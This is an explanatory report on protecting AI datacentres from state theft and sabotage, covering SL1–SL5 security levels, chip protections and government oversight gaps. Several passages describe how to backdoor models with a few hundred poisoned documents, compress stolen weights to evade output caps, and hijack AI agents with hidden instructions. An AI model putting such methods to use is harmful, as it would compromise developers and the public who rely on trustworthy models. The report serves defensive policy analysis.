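An insider's job determines what they can steal or damage. An engineer may be able to read weights or change training data, while a cleaner or electrician can plant a device. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer. Its experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

A state can bribe employees, as criminals do, but it can also threaten their relatives or train someone for years before they apply for a job. Each employer on the site, including builders and maintenance contractors, is responsible for its own staff. American Security Project found no US federal rule requiring background checks for everyone with access to an AI datacentre.

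Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as potential insiders, because companies let them act on internal systems with little supervision. An outsider who tricks an agent with hidden instructions may gain some of the agent's access.

### Power, cooling and building controls

Building-control systems, which contractors often manage remotely, tend to run old software with known flaws. A state could use them to disrupt a datacentre rather than to steal from it.

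An attacker may be able to disrupt a datacentre through its water or power supplier, without entering the site's own network. Many of the water companies that supply datacentres are small local utilities with few IT staff, according to the American Security Project. In 2023 Iranian hackers forced one in Pennsylvania to run part of its system by hand. So even modestly skilled attackers can cause some disruption, although stopping a large site with backup systems would be harder. The datacentre's operator is responsible for its own controls but has little say over the security of a water company or power grid.

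Attackers could also use a datacentre against the grid. An intruder in the software that schedules AI jobs could start or stop many of them at once, changing the site's power demand by more than 100 megawatts. The American Security Project warns that this could set off failures across connected networks.

### One break-in, two outcomes

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tricks an engineer at an AI company into revealing a password. The engineer works on training, so their account has access to the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the company saves in case of a fault.

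To steal the model, the service has to find a recent checkpoint, get permission to read the whole file and send a terabyte or more out of the datacentre. The transfer is the riskiest step because a file that large stands out. Once the file arrives, the service can run the model to confirm that the theft worked.

A state that wants to sabotage the model might use the same account to add a few doctored examples to the training data. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and that the larger models did not need more. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take this as a sign that a small number might be enough for a model of any size, although frontier models are much larger than those in the experiment. The documents would fit in an email attachment, and the attacker would be sending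 data into the datacentre rather than taking it out.

Some kinds of sabotage are easy to spot. If the intruder altered the weights directly, the model's error rate would jump compared with the company's earlier records. Repeated questioning would reveal a strong political slant, and tests would reveal a loss of capability. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the intruder could choose a trigger that the company is unlikely to test, such as the name of a particular government agency.

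A state could also slow training down by adding small bugs to the software that runs it. Large training runs often go wrong. Guo and Tomlinson describe "silent data corruption", in which a defective chip returns a wrong answer without any error message. An engineer who noticed a problem would have good reason to suspect a faulty chip before sabotage.

After a theft, the company's own copy of the model still works, but after sabotage the company has to find out when the tampering began, because every later checkpoint may be affected. It then has to repeat the training from before that point.

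Sabotage may fail because the company's filters remove the doctored data or later training weakens its effect, and the attacker may never find out whether it worked. An attacker with inside access has a better chance because it can study the filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI system failed to filter out poisoned examples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

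A state can also plant doctored text on public websites and hope that AI companies collect it. This gives the state less control over the result than breaking in would, but better security at the datacentre would not stop it.

### Why the gaps between companies stay open

A company that is solely responsible for a weakness can usually fix it alone. Fixing controller firmware can take much longer because several companies share the work. After NVIDIA found the flaws in AMI's firmware, AMI had to write the fixes and coordinate them with its customers, and datacentre operators then had to install them. NVIDIA published its own warnings in parallel to speed this up.

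A flaw in a shared standard can last even longer. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) describes controllers that give anyone who asks a scrambled form of a password, which an attacker can try to crack. The flaw has been public since 2013, but it lies in a specification that many manufacturers follow, so no single manufacturer can remove it for the whole industry. Operators could have taken these controllers off the internet, but 24,650 were still exposed.

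The company that would have to pay for better security may have little to lose from a breach. A cooling contractor would pay for tighter controls on its remote access, while the AI developer would suffer most from an attack through that access. Contracts can shift some of that cost, but only if the developer knows about the contractor and has enough influence over the firm that hired it.

The companies also have reasons to hide things from one another. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma". Customers want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators need to protect the site from malicious customers. The operator is often best placed to notice a theft in progress, but its customers may encrypt their data so that the operator can't see it.

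NIST's draft guidance covers a datacentre's computing systems and leaves power, cooling, staff and the supply chain to a separate project. The draft puts most of the burden of securing those systems on operators, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, even though they cannot rewrite a supplier's firmware.

Nobody has measured how long each route stays open, so only examples like these support the claim that shared weaknesses last longest. Companies can also neglect their own weaknesses. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone AI that staff had used the company's internal messaging system to report a serious weakness, which then went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared to be out of date.

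## What security would stop a state, and how far off are commercial sites?

RAND identified 38 routes an attacker could take to a model's weights, and few companies could afford to block them all. In 2024 it therefore proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Leading AI companies appear to be at about the third level. Two designs published in 2026 describe the fifth in fair detail. It would need new kinds of buildings and chips and would change how AI researchers work.

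### The five security levels

The attackers differ in how many people, how much time and how much money they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint RAND's definitions, which give rough upper limits for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
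| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders acting alone | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same.

The security levels are very unevenly spaced. The attackers SL5 is meant to stop have 100 times as many people and 1,000 times the budget of those SL3 is meant to stop, so a company at SL3 probably still has most of the work to do. RAND also claims less for SL5. It says a site at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop all or most of the relevant attacks, but that an SL5 site could at most "plausibly" be claimed to stop most of them.

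Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2 a company keeps its weights on servers, not laptops. At SL3 employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and far fewer of them have access. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware, because RAND assumes that a state knows of software flaws nobody else has found. SL5 adds complete isolation of the stored weights. RAND also wants two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

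Like RAND's list of attack routes, the scale covers only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research methods, and a company could reasonably aim for SL4 on one and SL2 on the other.

### A network within a network

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit started in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published its draft standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the draft but have not necessarily endorsed it.

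Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. It builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already follow. It assumes the attacker in the bottom row of the table, whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The draft is meant to protect research, training data and model outputs as well as weights, so it covers some kinds of sabotage that RAND's scale leaves out.

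The outer part of the design, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped. Researchers work there, and AI models can run their own experiments on confined machines. The network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every machine that has to read their weights. An enclave must fit in a single facility. It runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run new code inside it.

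Suppose a spy obtains a researcher's password. The spy can't use it remotely, because the SL5 Network has no connection to the outside. Someone who used it at a desk inside the network could query the model but couldn't open the weights file, because only approved programs in the enclave can read that file.

But answers and research results have to leave the enclave, so the draft also requires a hardware limit on outgoing data. This limit should hold even if an attacker has beaten every other defence unnoticed. Data that exceeds the limit must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives under physical protection.

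Outer-network traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If one has a flaw or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the data.

### The building and the staff

The building requirements come from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. The draft bans all wireless devices.

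Much of the rest is meant to stop attackers from reading secrets from the hardware's emissions. Equipment smooths the power supply, and the racks in a Weight Enclave need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping radio signal to one ten-billionth. These measures would not have stopped the drones that hit Amazon's sites.

The draft sorts employees into five levels of clearance. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights. Candidates fill in a form modelled on the one for American government clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews candidates and their references, and it repeats the screening every 13 months for people at the highest level.

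These rules would be a heavy burden at a large site, where repairs happen daily and a technician without top clearance would need a cleared escort for each one.

### What today's chips lack

A company can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Anthropic has explained that computing on encrypted data is not yet fast enough for AI models of this size. The weights therefore exist in readable form inside the chips, however well the building is protected.

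The SL5 draft calls for AI chips that protect model weights even from the servers that house the chips. Each chip must have a secret key installed at the factory to prove its identity, and must itself control which parts of its memory the server can read. It must also encrypt the data it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering.

Current chips meet these demands only in part. In NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory protection and code checks depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, so an attacker who broke into it might defeat both. The makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also found nothing in current products to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. They point to a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, which checks the order of operations and doesn't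 rely on the main processor.

VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system encrypts the links across a whole rack. That meets one of the draft's demands, but encrypted links alone would not protect a chip from someone who can open it up.

The general technique, in which hardware shields data while a program uses it, is called confidential computing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use. In a survey by an industry group that promotes it, 18 per cent of organisations were using it in production by the end of 2025 and 57 per cent were testing it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues in 2026 still ranked it fourth among all AI security priorities, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights eighth.

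Chip companies must build such features in before they finalise a design, so an AI developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a leading state's agents, since it can't use the government's records or legal powers. Privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois may also make it difficult to monitor staff closely.

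They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect doctored training data. The draft requires companies to quarantine all outside data and screen it before use, but it says the best current detectors are not good enough against a skilled attacker.

Links between distant sites are another problem, because even two encryption devices may not keep out a state. Weight Enclaves are not allowed to connect to one another directly, so a company that needed more chips than one facility could hold would have to carry drives between them, perhaps daily. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training a model this way may be infeasible.

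The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though it questions whether this gives outsiders any real assurance. It's hard to see why a foreign government or an insurer would accept that certification. The draft doesn't give a figure for the cap on outgoing data.

### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids several of these problems by leaving out training. It describes an SL5 site that only runs finished models (inference). Training requires a constant supply of new data and frequent code changes, whereas an inference site can keep its software fixed for long periods.

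The design divides the site into zones and joins them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A diode on the incoming side lets a question in but gives an intruder no way to send anything back along the same line. Users need answers, so the site must also have an outgoing path. That path needs its own checks, because a diode doesn't filter content and would pass a piece of a stolen model as readily as an answer.

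RAND also wants formal verification of the most important parts. Engineers describe exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that its design always does it, whereas ordinary testing can only sample the component's behaviour. Proof is practical only for simple components, so RAND recommends purpose-built parts with as few features as possible. A proof about the design does not rule out that somebody altered the chip at the factory or bribed a technician.

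RAND's researchers think such a site could be built today with proven technology. This is a big change from RAND's judgement two years earlier, and the site's narrower purpose explains much of the change. Nobody has yet shown that the design works in practice, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step.

The researchers say that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. They recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that its developer keeps changing. The site also can't protect a model before it arrives, so a state could still steal the weights or plant a backdoor while it is being trained elsewhere.

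### How long would a capped theft take?

The hardware cap is the one part of the SL5 draft whose effect is easy to calculate. If the cap were one megabit per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, a thief would need about 185 days to transfer a two-terabyte file, even using the whole connection.

A theft that takes 185 days gives the company time to notice. If the company has an independent 1 per cent chance of detecting it each day, the thief has about a 16 per cent chance (0.99^185) of finishing undetected.

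A thief can improve those odds by making the file smaller. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that the file can be compressed 16-fold with little damage to the model. The transfer would then take about 12 days, and the chance of finishing would rise to 89 per cent.

| Daily chance of detection | Chance of stealing the full file (185 days) | Chance with a file 16 times smaller (12 days) |
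|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 89% |
| 10% | Almost zero | 30% |

A cap therefore does little at a company that isn't watching for theft. With the 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues use, the thief usually succeeds even without compression.

The company can also lower the cap. At 62,500 bits per second, stealing the compressed model would again take 185 days. By the study's estimate, a page of text takes 24,000 bits, so the connection could still carry two to three pages a second. That might well be enough for a research team, especially if the enclave sends out only final answers and discards the model's intermediate reasoning, as the SL5 draft suggests.

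A cap of one megabit per second would not be enough for a popular product. If 100 million people each received ten pages a day, the service would need an average of about 278 megabits per second. Even 1 per cent of that capacity would be nearly three times the cap.

These figures may help explain a dispute among the experts RAND interviewed in 2024. Some thought that limits on output were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging. The first view seems right for a model that a company keeps for its own research, and the second for one it sells to the public.

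### How far can a thief shrink a model?

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed models have to work quickly. A thief could compress a model further and accept that restoring it would take much more effort. Brown and colleagues compressed two small open-weight models well beyond the usual limits, then retrained them briefly to repair the damage. For the smaller model, the retraining used about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training.

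They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The originals store each weight in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight after compression | Size reduction | MMLU score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% | 56.5% |
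| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% | 70.5% |

The study bases its claim of 16-fold compression on the 14-fold result for the smaller model. That result is impressive because the model lost less than two points. A model with random starting weights scored no better than chance after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

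The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the two models aren't directly comparable. Both are tiny by current standards. The study's example of a target has 1.8 trillion weights, more than 250 times as many as the larger model tested. MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model can still write software or carry out a long task, abilities a state might care about more.

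The study's most alarming figure is a 160-fold reduction for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. For this model, Brown and colleagues measured only the average difference between the restored and original weights. They lacked the computing resources to test whether the restored model could answer questions. A small average error suggests that a stolen copy might still work but doesn't prove it, so the figure is best treated as a hypothesis.

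Compression also helps a thief less if the original file already uses few bits per weight, and companies often run models at 8 or even 4. If the two-terabyte file already used 4 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about three and a half times smaller. The theft would then take 53 days, and the chance of finishing it would be 59 per cent rather than 89 per cent.

There is a slip in the study's formula for the length of a theft. In simplified form, it is

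T = M × c / B

where T is the time in days, M is the size of the model and B is the amount of data the thief can remove each day. Brown and colleagues describe c as the reduction in size. If c were 16, the formula would make the theft 16 times longer. It works only if c is the fraction of the file that remains, such as 1/16, and the study's own calculations do use 1/32. That is slightly more compression than in any row of the table above, so the study's headline claim that thefts could take days instead of months assumes a model with noticeable damage.

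The calculation leaves out some of the thief's difficulties. It assumes the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief moves, and it omits the work of compressing the model on the victim's own machines. That work would be a serious obstacle in a Weight Enclave, which runs only signed software. Still, the tests are good enough that a company setting a cap should assume the file could be compressed at least tenfold.

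Brown and colleagues also tested some defences. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Changing the weights regularly, so that pieces stolen at different times don't match, looked promising until the researchers found a way to realign the pieces, at least for a single layer.

A watermark worked better. The researchers hid a 128-bit message in the weights of one layer that recorded when and where that copy of the model was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without error after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

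A watermark can show which site a stolen model came from and roughly when it was taken, but it can't prevent the theft. The owner has to examine the stolen weights to read the watermark, so it would be most useful if the thief published or sold them, and it wouldn't help if a state ran the model in secret.

### Where commercial sites stand now

Developers' public promises have fallen well short of SL5. In 2025, Nevo reported in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He also reported that OpenAI had made no specific security commitment even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and has an interest in seeing companies adopt its scale.

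The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most commitments in such frameworks remain voluntary, and a company may have better security than it promises.

Estimates put companies' actual security at roughly SL3. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) placed most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. She thought the best might have begun on parts of SL4 and that some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies. The disputed security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 also came out close to SL3. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them can't show whether security improved.

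Outsiders will struggle to settle such disagreements, because RAND never intended its lists of measures as a formal test. A NIST workshop in July included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026), so even SL3, the middle of the scale, is only now getting a standard. Datacentres hold other security certificates, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the usual standards were not designed for sites that train advanced AI.

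Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. IAPS judged that planned datacentres were not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states either.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended), and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects continued.

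Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary access, fix known flaws and improve monitoring, but far too short to shield a building or redesign a chip, so the delay can't bring Anthropic to SL5. The delay does show that a leading developer will give up some speed for security when it has the choice.

### What SL5 would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would need tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the American government own them. An ordinary AI campus can cost a similar amount, as Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion. Nevo's figure is for building the sites and doesn't separate out the cost of security. The extra cost of securing a planned campus could be much smaller, but there is no good public estimate of it.

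IAPS points out that security is simpler and cheaper to design in from the start than to add later, and that sometimes it can't be added later at all. A company that opens an unshielded building in 2027 may have to rebuild part of it or move its most sensitive work elsewhere.

Companies may worry more about losing speed than about the money. Programmers are used to changing code and seeing the result at once, which the draft forbids inside a Weight Enclave. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection at SL4 and SL5 to reshape how companies operate, and to restrict researchers' travel and communication if a company also wants to protect its methods. Thiergart said in her talk that dividing information as strictly as American intelligence agencies do would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. Government clearances would take too long, many key engineers are not American citizens,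 and few want to move to a datacentre in the desert.

SL5 could also reduce a company's revenue, because an air-gapped model can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether SL5 sites could offer inference, and RAND's 2026 design solves this only for a few specialised users. A company could keep its newest model at SL5 and sell an older one from ordinary datacentres, but it would earn nothing directly from the newest one. That would make sense if the newest model were worth more for doing research than as a product, which is the case the SL5 draft mainly addresses. Otherwise, a company that took these precautions when its rivals didn't would fall behind them, while much of the benefit went to other people.

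### Can any site keep out a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. The history of espionage supports the first view, since foreign spies and leakers have repeatedly taken secrets from American intelligence agencies, which have far stricter security than any AI company.

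Thiergart replies that better security can still make an attack much more expensive. RAND's estimates of how often states attack support her. A leading state can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. If a site could stop the first kind, the state would have to use one of its few stronger operations, and so choose between stealing that model and pursuing another top priority. Reaching SL4 would therefore be a large gain even if SL5 proved impossible.

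Slowing a theft also helps, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. If copying the model took 185 days, its owner might have replaced it before the thief finished.

This reply is weakest for the most important models. Thiergart expects AI that can automate AI research to be among the most valuable resources on earth, and a state might willingly spend $1 billion and use one of its few top-priority operations to get it. A slow connection out of the enclave also does little against sabotage, because the cap doesn't apply to doctored training data coming in. The company would have to catch that data in quarantine, using detectors that Thiergart and colleagues already consider inadequate.

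## Why do governments struggle to protect datacentres they do not own?

A company that runs an AI datacentre pays the full cost of protecting it but suffers only part of the damage if a foreign state breaks in. It therefore tends to buy less security than is in the national interest. A government could provide the rest, but it often has little authority over the site and knows little about what happens inside.

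### Worth buying for the country but not for the company

As an illustration, suppose an AI developer could spend $100 million on protection that cuts the chance of a state stealing its newest model from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the company $500 million in lost business. It would cost the rest of the country $5 billion, because other companies and the armed forces would have to defend themselves against whoever held the model.

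| | Loss from a theft | Expected saving (8% of the loss) | Cost of protection | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $500 million | $40 million | $100 million | No |
| The whole country | $5.5 billion | $440 million | $100 million | Yes |

A government grant of a little over $60 million would change the company's decision, and the country would still gain far more than it spent. But the government would struggle to set the right amount, because the company knows the most about its own losses and would get a larger grant by understating them.

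Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor to use in a war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it.

Competition makes the problem worse. If the extra protection also delayed a datacentre by a month, and its owner lost $200 million of business to rivals as a result, the owner's cost would rise to $300 million. The country would lose much less than that if the rivals were domestic, because they would gain most of the business. A rule requiring every company to add the protection would remove much of this competitive disadvantage, although it wouldn't bind foreign competitors.

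Companies still have good reasons to protect models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. Competition may stop companies from reaching these levels, even if they could. The case that companies spend too little on security is much stronger than any estimate of how much more they should spend, because nobody has measured how much damage a stolen model would do to a country.

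### No agency in charge

The American government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency. AI datacentres do not have their own sector. The American Security Project concluded in June 2026 that no federal agency was responsible for analysing new risks to datacentres, coordinating with the industry or leading the response to an attack. It also found that no agency oversaw the link between datacentres and the water companies they depend on.

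CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, is the obvious candidate to take charge, as it already manages eight sectors. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation has called for an AI sector led by CISA. Companies in a designated sector can get free help, including threat intelligence and support after an attack.

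Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that he expected a turf war, because every department has to agree on who leads a new sector. The same problem has held up attempts to create a sector for space. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, warned that the existing 16 sectors work in very different ways, so adding another would not guarantee much. A programme that began in July 2026 could avoid the dispute by letting CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

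CISA has also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that companies now find it harder to know whom to tell about threats. CISA's acting director has said it will hire more than 300 people, but some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts.

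Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that in October 2026 Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, in charge of a new AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been missing from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) promises coordination between agencies, but datacentre operators still need to know which agency to contact.

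Britain designated datacentres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, so the lack of an American designation is a political choice.

### Private networks and secret intelligence

Governments can monitor their own networks for intruders, but they generally need a court order or the owner's consent to monitor a private one. The NSA, the American agency with perhaps the most expertise in foreign hacking, directs its surveillance abroad. Paul Nakasone, then its director, told Congress in 2021 that foreign hackers exploited this by working from servers inside the United States.

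An AI company could invite an American intelligence agency to watch its network, but the company might lose foreign customers who don't want the agency near their data. The agency might not learn much either, because customers can encrypt their traffic.

Intelligence agencies can also learn about planned attacks by spying on the attackers, but they may be unable to share the details because a precise warning could reveal how they got the information. Recipients usually need a security clearance, and few AI companies are set up to handle classified material. Gekker and colleagues describe clearance investigations that cover finances, foreign contacts, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes include a lie detector test. Many AI engineers are foreign citizens, who usually can't get a clearance.

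A company can get security clearances for a few of its security staff, but they may be unable to explain a threat to the colleagues who have to act on it. For example, a cleared security chief who learns that a supplier has been compromised may have to persuade uncleared engineers to replace the supplier's equipment without telling them why. Agencies can avoid this by writing unclassified versions of their warnings, which are easier to act on but leave out detail.

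The American government has started to share more information with companies. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, which uses advanced AI to find software flaws and sends information on threats and repairs to government and private defenders, according to S&P Global (2026). The government also plans a centre where companies and agencies would exchange intelligence on threats to AI security, but the news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that there was no timeline for creating it.

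### Attacks the government never hears about

The government also needs information that companies often don't share. IAPS says most AI companies have no duty to report security incidents, and cites OpenAI's silence about its 2023 breach as an example. The American Security Project found that datacentres rarely report physical intrusions either.

Bloomberg Government notes that datacentre operators may have to report certain incidents under state laws or to financial regulators. But these rules mostly protect personal data and investors. An operator might not have to report a spy who copied a research method, or one who got into the building and was caught before taking anything.

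IAPS wants companies to report near misses as well as successful attacks. A failed attack can reveal a state's methods while there is still time to warn the next target. Companies gain little from reporting failed attacks voluntarily, because the warning mostly helps their rivals.

CISA, America's cybersecurity agency, had planned to study how a datacentre failure could spread to other sectors, such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work in early 2026. Without that research, officials will find it harder to justify spending public money on protecting datacentres.

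### Too few experts

More than a thousand people have left CISA since the cuts began, including many AI security specialists, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* that the agency is now recruiting people who can move between sectors. Generalists make sense for a small agency with many responsibilities, but they may not know how to secure a rack of AI chips.

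Banerjee and Aarne argue that most AI companies lack the specialised expertise to defend against foreign intelligence services, while federal agencies have decades of experience. Companies can hire people from those agencies, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but the government then loses their expertise.

### How many sites would a government have to protect?

Britain had about 500 datacentres in 2024 and the United States about 5,000, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* (2024). These figures include every kind of datacentre, and no government could give all of them close protection.

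Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), in *Data centres*, a briefing for the British parliament, sort datacentres by owner and use.

| Type | Who owns or runs it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | A single organisation | The same organisation |
| Co-location | A company that rents out space | Several customers with their own equipment |
| Hyperscale | A major cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google | The cloud company and its customers |
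| AI | Varies | Companies that train or run AI models |

The categories overlap, since a hyperscaler can own an AI datacentre. A government that wants to protect a co-location site may have to deal with the landlord and every tenant, whereas one organisation can make all the decisions in an enterprise datacentre.

AI computing is concentrated in far fewer places than these national totals suggest. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of datacentre capacity, with an average of 4 megawatts per site. The government has named five AI Growth Zones, each able to support datacentres of more than 500 megawatts. One 500-megawatt campus would equal about a quarter of the country's present capacity.

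The government expects Britain to need about 6 gigawatts of datacentre capacity by 2030. If all the growth came from 500-megawatt campuses, there would be eight new ones, and a government could realistically give that many special protection. Vetting their permanent staff would also be manageable. A planned £10 billion campus at Blyth in northern England should have about 400 permanent on-site jobs, far fewer than the thousands of temporary workers needed to build a large campus.

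Protecting the largest sites doesn't protect every copy of a model. A developer may train a model on one campus and then run it for customers in many other datacentres, each of which needs a copy of the weights. A state trying to steal the weights could target the least secure of these datacentres.

Construction is also moving faster than regulation. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Lava Labs concluded that companies are building AI datacentres faster than they are securing them. Delays may give governments some time to catch up, and give companies a chance to design security in from the start. The American Security Project says about 60 per cent of the datacentre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, mainly for lack of power.

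### Foreign owners and foreign locations

Many new datacentres will be outside the West because power and permits are easier to get there. IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable. The host government may have the police and soldiers to guard the site, while the owner's government has the relevant intelligence. Neither can fully protect the site alone, and they may not trust each other.

The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack in a crisis disrupts them. After Iran's strikes on Amazon, these are practical questions for any country that hosts an American datacentre. American ownership might make the site a target, though the host may have assumed it would bring American protection.

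Foreign ownership complicates security at home too. A British agency that wants to warn a datacentre about a spy may find that the people who need to know work abroad for an American company. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 about ownership safeguards for large AI sites, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the critical infrastructure designation and to planned legislation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026).

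### Governments get hacked too

IAPS acknowledges that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. One of the worst breaches is relevant to proposals for government vetting because it exposed background-check records. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen these records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, and American officials named China as the leading suspect. The records contained personal information that a spy could use to recruit or blackmail someone.

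If the government vetted AI researchers in the same way, it would create another such file. Vetting might still be worthwhile, but only if the government could keep the results safe.

These breaches show that transferring a datacentre to the state would not by itself make it safe. They don't show that government security is worse than a company's, because government systems hold more secrets and probably attract more determined attackers. A useful comparison would require figures on how often similar attacks succeed against each, and none are public.

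### How states protect other private industries

**Nuclear power.** The United States has the world's largest fleet of nuclear reactors, and private companies own most of them, but no plant can run without a federal licence. The regulator requires background checks on staff who enter sensitive areas, and it has long tested the guards with mock attacks. Nevo cites these checks as a precedent for AI companies. Former officials and industry insiders told Bloomberg Government that datacentre security should perhaps move closer to that of nuclear plants.

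Under a long-standing federal rule, owners of nuclear plants don't have to design them to withstand attacks by an enemy state, because national defence is the government's job. It would be odd to expect more of datacentre owners. Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect than AI datacentres in one respect, because reactors change slowly while datacentres constantly receive new software and replacement parts.

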